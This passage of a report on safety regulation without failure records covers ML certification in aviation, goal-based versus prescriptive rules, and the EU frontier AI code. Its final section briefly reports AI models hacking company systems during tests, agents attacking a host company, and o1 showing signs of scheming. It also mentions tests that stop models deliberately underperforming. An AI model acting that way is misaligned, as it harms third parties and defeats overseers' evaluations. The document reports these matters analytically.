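Restricting scope limits the harm from a mistake and makes a useful field history possible. Designers of large aircraft commonly allow a failure with major effects about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without such a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence. A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate those hours in one year. Supporting the target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, would take the same fleet 10,000 years. Freezing the model also helps, because each change would restart the count. But good experience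 at level C can't by itself justify a move to level A.

The limits also exclude some of the most attractive uses. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that the air taxi company Joby Aviation uses machine learning for only three functions in its automated flight system: navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. A failure in one of these may be no worse than major if a pilot is watching, but could easily be catastrophic without one.

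A function often falls into level C or D because a pilot can notice its mistakes. But the draft does not cover human factors, such as whether a pilot who has followed a hundred good recommendations will still question the next one. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The committee is preparing a separate report on human factors and another on information security, which the draft also leaves out. Until the human factors report appears, a company has to justify its reliance on the pilot by other means.

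### Europe: guidance before approvals

EASA began with a roadmap in February 2020. It then ran studies with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft. The second study took ten months and contributed to EASA's first guidance, according to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021).

That guidance was a concept paper, which describes the evidence EASA expects from applicants but isn't law. The first issue, published in December 2021, covers systems that assist a person, which EASA calls level 1. (These levels describe how much a person is involved and are separate from assurance levels A to E.) The second issue, published in March 2024, adds level 2, in which the system makes decisions or takes actions itself under human oversight. A proposed third issue, released for comment on 3 June 2026, adds level 3, in which a person may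 be far away or absent. It also adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

The agency has also started to write rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it partly because, under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

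A company that reads these papers knows early what data and tests to prepare, but EASA has to write about problems before many people have tried to solve them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that learning assurance depends on a definition of the conditions in which the model must work, but that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to write one. They propose a table-based format and try it on a collision-avoidance system. Their definition was more detailed than others for the same use, so two competent teams can evidently define the same task differently. The teams would then collect different test data, and their results would not be comparable.

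EASA had hoped to rely on ED-324 for much of the technical detail but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, was concerned that the standard would arrive too late to support the new rules. EASA published its own proposal more than a year before the standard's current target date.

### The United States: the Collins cruise-level adviser

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started later. It hired Pham as chief adviser on machine learning in June 2022 and began writing a roadmap in May 2023, according to *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024). The roadmap appeared in 2024 and contains principles instead of detailed requirements. The FAA wants to use existing methods wherever they work, start with functions that can do little harm, and learn from real applications before it generalises. It separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which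 continues to change, and will begin with learned AI.

Its main example is a small program from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The best altitude for an airliner depends on things like its weight and the wind, and changes as it burns fuel. An ordinary algorithm can calculate it but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins trained a compact neural network to do it instead. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function falls into level D, the lowest level that has any objectives.

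Collins chose it for that reason. Kyle Ford, a senior engineer at the company, told a conference in 2025 that it was not a new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path. He also said Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

The company first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's structure and operating conditions, the source of the training data and how engineers had selected them, the training method, and test results that compared the network's performance with the requirements. The FAA then used an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant record a new certification question and agree how to settle it. The approved paper sets out which evidence Collins can offer in place of the usual traceability and coverage, and it applies under several of the FAA's equipment standards. As in Europe, the requirements were not relaxed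 because the network was a small part of a larger program.

This success showed that a neural network can get through the existing American process, but Collins had unusually favourable conditions. Its engineers already had an algorithm that calculates good answers, so they could presumably generate as many test cases as they wanted and check the network's output against known results. The developer of a runway finder has no such algorithm, so people have to label the pictures, and they have to fly in fog to collect some of them. Errors in runway position are also more dangerous than errors in cruising altitude, which usually waste fuel rather than kill people.

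Learning from single cases also requires sharing the lessons. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that regulators publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI, so that applicants know what to expect. They also want the FAA and EASA to run joint projects and accept each other's findings. Otherwise a company may have to certify the same network twice, which could be too expensive to be worthwhile. AIA, the trade association of American aerospace companies, warns that the rules could become harder to harmonise if one regulator moves too quickly alone. The two approaches overlap in practice, though, since EASA also handles early applications case by case, with special conditions based on its concept papers.

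### Should regulators judge the process or the finished model?

The FAA takes part in the work on ED-324 but objects to its emphasis. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, report that the agency thinks the draft concentrates on how developers build a model, and too little on evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft. In meetings with industry it has listed six properties that an applicant should turn into requirements and then demonstrate:

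| Property | What it might mean for the cruise-level adviser |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely its answers match the right ones in the data |
| Behaviour | What it recommends inside its intended conditions, and what it does outside them |
| Expected error | How far its recommendation will be from the best altitude on new flights |
| Level of confidence | How sure the statistics allow us to be of that figure |
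| Sensitivity | How much the recommendation moves if the reported wind changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover every valid combination of weight, wind and temperature |

The objection is consistent with the regulator's decades of accepting DO-178, because the process in DO-178C makes people read and understand the program, while even a good process for machine learning doesn't. A team could document every picture it collected and still train a network that mistakes cones for helicopters.

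The committee has a partial answer, because its slides describe the draft as performance-based, with requirements for how well the model must work and how much error is acceptable. Developers must also test the finished model in the second V. The disagreement therefore seems to be about how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Measuring the finished model gives more direct evidence, but only if the tester has enough suitable cases.

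### How many test cases?

Suppose a tester wants to know a trained network's true error rate, the share of inputs it will get wrong in service. The tester tries n cases and records the share of errors. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result in probability theory, the chance that the observed share differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 95% confidence, the tester sets this bound equal to 0.05, which gives n = ln(40) / (2ε²), or about 1.84 / ε².

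The tester needs about 18,400 cases to estimate the network's error rate to within one percentage point. If the network gets 2% of them wrong, its true error rate is probably between 1% and 3%. Estimating the rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.84 million cases, because ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many cases.

These numbers are conservative because the inequality holds for any true error rate. When errors are rare, other methods need fewer cases. If the error rate is about 1%, the approximation commonly used for opinion polls gives a margin of error of 0.001 with about 38,000 cases. If the network makes no errors in 3,000 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.001 on the error rate.

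The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which makes them hard to collect. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 18,400 in about ten minutes, but pictures from one approach to one airport are closer to a single case. To get 18,400 independent cases, a company might need pictures from thousands of separate flights.

The formula also assumes that the model was final before the test. If developers train 1,000 versions and use the test set to choose the best, its score may be partly due to luck. To allow for this, they would need about 53,000 cases instead of 18,400. As with test mileage, the cases must also resemble those in service.

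A network's failure rate per hour depends on how its errors are spread over time, as well as on its error rate per picture. At 30 pictures a second, a network with an error rate of 0.001 misreads about 108 pictures an hour. Scattered errors go unnoticed because the next picture corrects each one, but if all 108 occur within the same four seconds of fog, the aircraft loses track of the runway.

### Generalisation bounds and the MLEAP project

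EASA's concept papers require applicants to give quantifiable generalisation bounds. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error rate on the data developers used and its error rate on new data, and a bound is a mathematical limit on this gap. The calculation with 18,400 test cases provides one kind of bound. Another kind uses the training data, of which developers have far more. Because training picks the weights that fit those data best, this second kind has to allow for every network that training could have produced.

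A simple version of such a bound shows how it weakens as networks grow. A network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, is one of 2^8000 possible networks. If it is trained on a million independent examples, an extension of Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to about 5 percentage points. For a network with 10 million weights, the same formula gives a limit of more than 500 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

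More refined bounds do better, and EASA funded a project to measure by how much. The project, called MLEAP, ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of about 1.46 million euros, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They worked on three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, and using a neural network in place of the large tables in a collision-avoidance system for drones.

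For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise enough to give some confidence that performance on the test data would continue. For deep networks, the large kind used in most image and speech systems, the results were inconclusive. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues add in *MLEAP Final Report* that some measures developers use to predict generalisation get worse as generalisation improves. All the bounds also depend on assumptions about the quality of the data. Galibert and colleagues advise developers to supplement the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis. Error analysis matters because a model with 95% accuracy may still make all its mistakes in one dangerous situation.

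The project also looked at robustness, meaning whether a model keeps working when its input changes. Developers can prove robustness mathematically, but for most networks each proof holds only near a particular input. For example, they might prove that a network will still find the runway in one picture if every pixel becomes slightly darker. That proof would not cover a picture of another runway, and there are too many possible pictures to check each one.

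EASA is therefore asking for a guarantee that nobody can yet derive from a deep network's training data. A developer can still use a separate test set, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the size of the network, but the test cases must still represent real flights. Galibert and colleagues found more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools they tried could measure even a few of these factors separately, and an expert had to interpret every result carefully.

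## Prescriptive and goal-based rules compared across the cases

The trouble with a goal, as with EASA's generalisation bounds, is that nobody may know how to meet it. A prescriptive rule has a different difficulty, because its drafters must already know which part or test works. Without a failure record, drafters are short of both kinds of knowledge, and all the rules described so far are mixtures:

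| Case | Kind of rule | Substitute for failure data | Acceptance criterion | Who judges compliance | How new evidence enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Goals, with prescribed assumptions | Imagined accidents, expert judgement, failure rates of ordinary parts | Set by the regulator, e.g. 25 rem or 2,200°F | The regulator | New rules after research or accidents |
| Driver assistance (ISO 21448) | One broad goal, mostly process objectives | Human crash statistics, test driving, searches for scenarios | Chosen by the developer | Usually the developer | Monitoring in use, new editions |
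| Driverless cars (UL 4600) | Process: write a safety case | Structured argument, lessons from other fields | Chosen by the developer | An assessor, possibly an employee | Indicators correct the safety case; anyone can propose a new prompt |
| Driverless cars (UN, 2026) | Goals, backed by audit, tests and a safety case | Structured argument, comparison with a human driver | A competent and careful driver, with no agreed measure | A public authority, where approval is required | Compulsory reports to authorities |
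| Machine learning in aircraft (draft) | Process, with performance requirements | Restricted scope, evidence about development | Depends on how much harm a failure could do | The aviation regulator | Single approvals, later editions |

In most of these cases, whoever decides whether a technology is safe enough also sets the criterion. Regulators who judge reactor safety themselves have set numerical criteria, while ISO and UL leave both the decision and the criterion largely to the developer. The UN rules are the exception, because an authority makes the decision without an agreed way to measure safety.

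"Goal" also covers requirements that are checked in very different ways. An inspector can check a calculated fuel temperature against 2,200 degrees, but "no unreasonable risk" can't be checked that way. An assessor working with ISO 21448 or UL 4600 therefore mainly checks whether the developer looked for hazards, set a limit and argued for it.

### The argument for goals when knowledge is thin

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule would require the owner to put up a rail one metre high, while a goal-based rule would require the owner to keep people from falling off, by a rail or anything else that works. Penny and Eaton worked for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and were helping to write SW01, a goal-based rule for air traffic control software.

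Their main argument is that goal-based rules keep responsibility with the owner. If the law requires a one-metre rail and somebody falls over it, an owner who fitted one has complied, and people blame the regulator. Under a goal-based rule, the owner has to justify the rail and remains responsible if it is too low. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, works on the same principle, that those who create a risk are best placed to control it.

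Prescriptive rules also go out of date, because drafters base them on past experience. In an innovative industry, they may be irrelevant or even create new dangers. Penny and colleagues think such rules quite probably end up preventing companies from using the best current practice. For example, a rule that every driverless car must carry a particular laser sensor would prevent manufacturers from using a better one instead until a committee changed the rule.

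These arguments are stronger against prescription than for goal-based rules. A goal-based rule works best when somebody can measure the result, but a new technology has too short a record to measure how often rare accidents happen. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that such rules work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Coglianese also finds that the arguments for them are largely theoretical, with little research on how they have worked.

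Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, examined a third option, in which the regulator requires companies to plan for the risk themselves. Food safety rules in most developed countries work this way. A factory has to identify every point where food could become contaminated, decide how to prevent it, and keep records showing that staff do so. According to Coglianese and Kagan (2007), in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, this approach is most useful when results are hard to monitor and companies differ so much that no single remedy suits them all. Both conditions hold for driverless cars, which helps explain why UL and the UN drafters arrived at safety cases and audits. But Coglianese and Lazer also found that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production, and that "good management" is ambiguous. A process rule therefore gives the regulator more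 work than a rule that prescribes a part or sets a measurable result.

Developers know their design better than anyone else, but they don't always know how it will fail. Cruise's engineers, for example, thought it unrealistic to track a pedestrian through a collision.

### What prescription does better

Anybody with a tape measure can check a one-metre rail. An inspector checking an argument that a warning sign is enough has to know how many people read signs, and may have to argue with the owner's consultant about it. A small authority can therefore enforce the rail requirement with far fewer specialists.

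Prescription also makes it easier to treat companies equally. Chester Bowles ran American price controls in the Second World War, and Coglianese and Kagan quote his rule of thumb that 20% of companies will obey any regulation, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey if they think the 5% will get caught. The 5% are fairly easy to identify under a prescriptive rule, but under a goal-based one an evasive company and an inventive one may both submit a long argument for doing something unusual.

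A company can also meet a measured goal without achieving what the regulator wanted. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes an American laboratory test for truck engines that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Manufacturers built engines that passed. After some time on the road, the engines' computers allegedly changed the fuel mixture, making the engines more responsive but increasing emissions. A rule requiring a particular exhaust filter would have been harder to evade this way, but it would also have excluded cleaner engines that didn't need the filter.

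Prescriptive rules do not always require a failure record. The UN drafters could base Regulation 157's collision formula on the physics of braking. The variety of events on city streets ruled out a similar formula there, and more crash data would only partly have helped.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

The best-documented failure of a goal-based regime involved ordinary housing in New Zealand, which replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code on 1 January 1993. Builders could follow an approved method or show that an "alternative solution" met the code. The Building Act 1991 also let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve plans and inspect work. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the government had prepared the change for years, and Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes around the same time.

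From the mid-1990s, a Mediterranean style of house became popular. It had no eaves to keep rain off the walls, and a continuous outer skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene. Wind drove rain into cracks and joints in the skin. Many houses had no cavity behind it to drain the water, and from 1995 many had frames of untreated timber, which rotted.

In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 dwellings had the problem. Using the consensus figure of 42,000, it estimated that repairs would cost a total of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, or about NZ$270,000 per dwelling. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, reports that other experts have put the total at NZ$23 billion.

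The political scientist Peter May studied the episode in 2003. According to Coglianese and Kagan's summary of his study, many builders used their new freedom to try cheaper and less suitable materials. The houses apparently met the specific standards for structural integrity, but the code did not clearly address protection from wet weather, so inspectors had little definite to check for damp.

Several decisions together caused the damage. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, describe how builders and officials gradually made separate changes for different reasons, each of which removed one of a house's defences against water. Eaves kept most of the rain off, a cavity drained what got through, and treated timber survived what remained. Reactor designers call this layering defence in depth and, unlike the housebuilders, had to show a regulator what would happen if several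 layers failed together. Even the people who warned about individual changes to houses did not foresee the combined effect.

News of the failures also spread slowly. A builder who found a rotten part would probably have replaced it without suspecting that the whole method of construction was at fault. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code. The official inquiry, led by Don Hunn, began only in February 2002, nine years after the code took effect. According to Mosley, the builders the inquiry consulted agreed that proper drainage and flashings (the strips that seal joints against water) would have added little to the cost of a house.

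The duty to justify a design also shifted away from the people who chose it. Many builders and architects had traded through limited companies that no longer existed when the rot appeared. Under New Zealand law each negligent party can be liable for the whole loss, so councils paid much of it, and the central government later paid part. Owners also have only ten years to sue. Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000, where the defects were discovered in 2024, too late to sue anyone. Units that had sold for up to NZ$850,000 were then worth about NZ$420,000, a loss of about NZ$26 million across the complex.

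It is less clear how much of this was the goal-based code's fault. The change in the timber standard was a separate decision, and the government had also dropped its apprenticeship scheme for builders. Layton points out that the repair bill is not the net cost of the new code, since some houses would have leaked under the old rules too. Converting the NZ$11.3 billion to 1991 prices reduces it to NZ$5.6 billion. After other adjustments, including discounting costs that came years later, Layton puts the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion. Zuccollo and Hensen say a productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the new code would have offset this, and they call the evidence of a net loss inconclusive.

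That correction to the headline figure is fair, but the people who gained from cheaper building were mostly not the ones left with a rotten house. Zuccollo and Hensen conclude that even a rule with a net benefit won't last if it can impose huge losses on one group and has no plan for them. The government rewrote the Building Act in 2004. Peter Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the new regime as still performance-based but more conservative. Councils now need accreditation to approve buildings, and when Layton wrote, no private certifier had obtained it.

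### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe. The original design and later modifications had created the danger, and the aircraft's safety case should have revealed it.

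Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

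In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the fatal hazard was among those nobody had dealt with properly. The safety case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment that contained both fuel and hot pipes. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. The final sign-off took place during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon.

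The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. A long record can mislead when it replaces an argument. If a fleet had flown a hypothetical 300,000 hours without such a fire, the rule of three would support a claim of fewer than one fire per 100,000 hours, which is far short of the aviation target for a catastrophic failure. The Nimrod's record was also out of date in some respects, because the aircraft had aged, were flying harder in Iraq and Afghanistan, and had gained equipment for air-to-air refuelling. Repeated fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had been a warning, but people had come to regard them as normal.

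Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote at great length, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process rather than the substance.

According to Penny and colleagues, Lord Cullen's 1990 report on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster was one of the main reasons British regulators moved towards goal-based rules. About ten years later, Cullen investigated a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London and heard that railway safety cases had become bureaucratic, that outside consultants often wrote them, and that auditors concentrated on paper trails. One witness, a former railway inspector, said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

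### Confirmation bias, and some replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more basic criticism in 2011. Because of confirmation bias, a person told to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysts do. If she is right, even a competent and honest team could write a misleading safety case.

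The Nimrod safety case is consistent with this, since its writers started out believing the aircraft was safe. But it is weak evidence for the general claim, because the work was also careless, and a careless hazard analysis might have missed the hot pipe too.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them under the name "Risk Cases". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by the military itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, wanted the argument to conclude that "the risks are controlled", with a list of places where more work is needed. That conclusion might make more difference than the new name, which changes little by itself. An engineer who finds a hazard could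 add it to the document, whereas before, the finding would have undermined the document's conclusion.

Kelly also thinks a safety case needs both the skill to build the argument and the skill to attack its assumptions, and that the second is too often missing. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but the sign-off still went ahead. To counter confirmation bias, an outside critic needs the time and knowledge to find gaps in the argument, and the authority to stop the work until someone closes them.

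Developers can also search for doubts themselves by listing what would make each claim false and then looking for evidence of it. For the claim that a car detects pedestrians in time, the list might include people in yellow jackets, people in wheelchairs, and a person lying on the ground. UL 4600's prompts and indicators help with part of this search, but someone still has to think of the doubts.

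Others want a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the evidence. SW01 contained an early form of this. Penny and colleagues distinguished direct evidence, such as a test result, from backing evidence that the test was sound. For pedestrian detection, the direct evidence might be a miss rate of 0.2%, and the backing evidence a check that the pictures included rain and darkness and were labeled correctly. For more critical functions, they also expected a second, independent argument for the same claim, partly because testing alone can't convincingly show more than about 100,000 hours between failures.

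Some researchers go further and quantify confidence in an argument. Suppose an argument needs all ten of its steps to hold, and an assessor is 90% confident in each. If the steps are independent, the assessor should be only 35% confident in the conclusion. If they all hold or all fail together, the figure is 90%. The result depends on how the steps are related, which is usually unknown.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in 2017 and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors had usually offered an example with a plausible answer, without a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway constructed cases where the methods gave implausible answers.

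There is similarly little evidence about whether safety cases prevent accidents. The Nimrod inquiry shows that a bad safety case can fail to prevent a disaster, but one failure isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and nobody counts the hazards engineers fix while writing a good one. The aviation software standard DO-178 has a better record, but that record is for the standard as a whole. A drafter choosing between prescriptive and goal-based rules therefore has to rely mostly on argument.

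### What a goal-based rule depends on

Both failures happened under rules that sound reasonable, so whether a goal-based regime works must depend largely on the arrangements around the rule. The most important is an assessor who can refuse approval. New Zealand's private certifiers competed for builders' business, so a strict one could presumably have lost customers. An employee assessing a driverless car under UL 4600 faces similar pressure from colleagues. Reactor and aviation regulators can withhold a licence, and so can the authorities under the UN Regulation.

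The power to refuse is of little use to an assessor who can't see or understand the evidence. Penny and colleagues found that some contractors struggled to write a reasonable argument even after several years of goal-based defence standards, because safety specialists were scarce and joined only after others had finished the design. Penny and colleagues expected these habits to take years to change. They also advised regulators to define in advance what kinds of argument and evidence they would accept, so that assessors don't have to debate hopeless ones.

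Somebody also has to state the acceptance criterion and how to measure it, or the assessor can only judge whether the developer has been consistent. The criterion can consist of several limits, as Koopman and Widen want for driverless cars.

Reports from service then show whether the assessor was right. Such reporting is the weakest part of most of the regimes in the table. Under UL 4600 a company can keep a failed indicator to itself, and no central body is yet responsible for combining the reports that the UN rules require. New Zealand's experience suggests that this matters a good deal, because each builder and council saw a few wet houses and nobody saw the pattern for years.

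In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) compared regimes for buildings, food and nuclear power that prescribe systems or results instead of actions. May found gaps in accountability at several levels and a risk of subtle regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The risk of capture seems greater where the industry employs nearly all the experts, as the driverless car industry does. An assessor who depends on the developer to explain the system may gradually adopt the developer's view of what is reasonable.

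### How goals turn into prescriptions

A goal-based rule often becomes more prescriptive as people learn what works. Reactor designers had a general duty to keep the core cool, and in 1988 the NRC added a specific rule on the total loss of power. The UN rules mostly require careful driving, but in the situation from the Cruise crash they specifically require the vehicle to remain stopped. A manufacturer can no longer argue that such an event is too unlikely to plan for.

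The scope of ISO 21448 allows for the same change. If emergency braking becomes as well understood as airbags, a future edition could exclude it too and leave it to a conventional standard with fixed tests.

It seems sensible for a committee to start with a broad goal and a duty to justify the design, then collect reports, and prescribe a remedy once the same hazard has appeared often enough and one answer is clearly best. Prescribing too early may make a bad design mandatory, but if the committee never prescribes, every new company has to work out the answer for itself, and some will get it wrong. Older prescriptions also need review, because a remedy that suited one generation of cars may be unnecessary or harmful in the next.

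So far the speed of revision has depended more on who had to agree than on the kind of rule. UL produced three editions in three years before its long pause, while ISO took nearly three and a half years to turn its specification into a standard and about as long again to mark it for revision. Both documents are voluntary. Changes have usually been slower where the text has legal force or regulators rely on it. The UN forum was an exception, extending Regulation 157 within two years. The aviation software standard went nineteen years between its 1992 and 2011 versions, the joint committee on machine learning has worked for seven years without publishing a first edition, and New Zealand took eleven years to replace its Building Act regime.

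Even when a danger is known, a rule to address it can take years. The NRC's rule on total loss of power came thirteen years after the Reactor Safety Study pointed to the problem, and the UN forum's rule against moving after a collision came almost three years after the Cruise crash.

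## Frontier AI: the rules written so far

Companies that build frontier AI release new models every few months, so a rule that takes three years to write will be several models out of date by the time it is finished. Legislators and the companies have still written many rules since 2023, most of them about disasters that no model has yet caused.

### What the record contains

Smaller failures are accumulating. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July 2026 that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A few days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People also misuse models to produce deceptive content and support cyberattacks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*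 (Pistillo, 2025) cites tests in which OpenAI's o1 model showed signs of scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not give it).

No model has caused a catastrophe, such as an epidemic started with its help. This is weak evidence of safety because the danger depends on abilities that earlier models lacked. We can learn very little about the safety of a model that can help design a pathogen from years of harmless use of one that can't. Frontier AI therefore shares two of the difficulties described for boilers: rare harms have had too little time to appear, and the record mostly covers different designs.

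### Drafting the European code

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, explain that standards bodies were expected to need up to three years for the technical details, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

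The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, appointed independent experts to write the code. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria, which included expertise and having no financial interest. Three working groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter. Their chairs were Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They sent 427 submissions before drafting began, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

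Participants could comment but, unlike members of an ISO committee, did not vote. Torchio and Goodger point out that no EU law governs how to draft such a code, which leaves much to the Commission's discretion. This let the chairs finish about nine months after their appointment, far sooner than the committee on machine learning in aircraft.

The text became less prescriptive over successive drafts. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes key performance indicators in the second draft, of December 2024. The drafters dropped them from the third, of March 2025. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes this as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations, and says the third draft also narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation. The third draft had 16 safety commitments, and the final version of 10 July 2025 has ten,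 partly because the drafters merged some.

The final version also dropped the commitment to protect whistleblowers and the adequacy assessments for providers, though the code still lists not retaliating against staff as one example of a healthy risk culture. Torchio and Goodger welcome another change, the removal of a ranking that had made some risks, such as large-scale discrimination, look optional. But the final text still names four risks that every signatory must assess, and leaves the company to decide which others qualify.

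In March 2025, Benifei and other members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act urged the Commission to reject any code that didn't protect society against systemic risks (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). In July, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, lawmakers complained that Parliament had not been consulted, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. An industry association called the same text overly prescriptive. Companies had to be involved because they know most about the models, but showing them the last changes before legislators saw them gave them an advantage that had little to do with expertise.

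### From a list of risks to a release

Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the full final text on an unofficial website. Suppose a company is training a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Under the code, it goes through these steps:

1. It writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce risks. The framework sets trigger points, such as an amount of training, at which the company runs quick tests. It also forecasts when the company's models will become more dangerous.
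2. It identifies the risks. The four compulsory ones are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it describes how the harm could come about.
3. It tests the model's abilities, using methods that prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. Independent evaluators must normally test it too. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, though an estimate can be as loose as "moderate".
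4. It compares the result with its own risk tiers. One tier might be a model that gives no more help than a search engine, and the next a model that can guide a biology graduate through the whole process. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model can do.
5. It adds a safety margin for faulty tests, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people find ways around. If it judges the risk acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise it must strengthen its safeguards and assess the risk again.
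6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

The company therefore sets its own acceptance criterion, as under ISO 21448 and UL 4600. It must justify the criterion to a public authority, which UL 4600 doesn't require, but it doesn't need the authority's approval before release. The Model Report isn't due until the release date, and the AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the company supplies an interim version.

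Torchio and Goodger think this is too late and want companies to share interim reports earlier. The July break-ins, in which Anthropic's models hacked into other companies during testing, support their view because they show that a model can cause harm before it goes on sale.

The code is more prescriptive about the theft of model weights. Companies must protect them against a range of attackers, including a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to a million euros. An appendix lists measures such as 256-bit encryption, and a company may replace any of these only with something that achieves the same objective. Like the design-basis accident for reactors, a defined attacker gives inspectors something definite to check, but a stronger attacker may still steal the weights.

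The code also addresses the need to gather evidence afresh for each new model. A company can skip some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't add to the risk, and must create no new way for the harm to happen. This is sensible for a minor update but offers little help with a frontier model, which companies build to score higher. A model already on sale before July 2025 can also serve as the reference without a full assessment, if the company understands it well and has no other reason to doubt its safety. ISO/IEC's warning that a product without incidents is not necessarily low-risk applies here.

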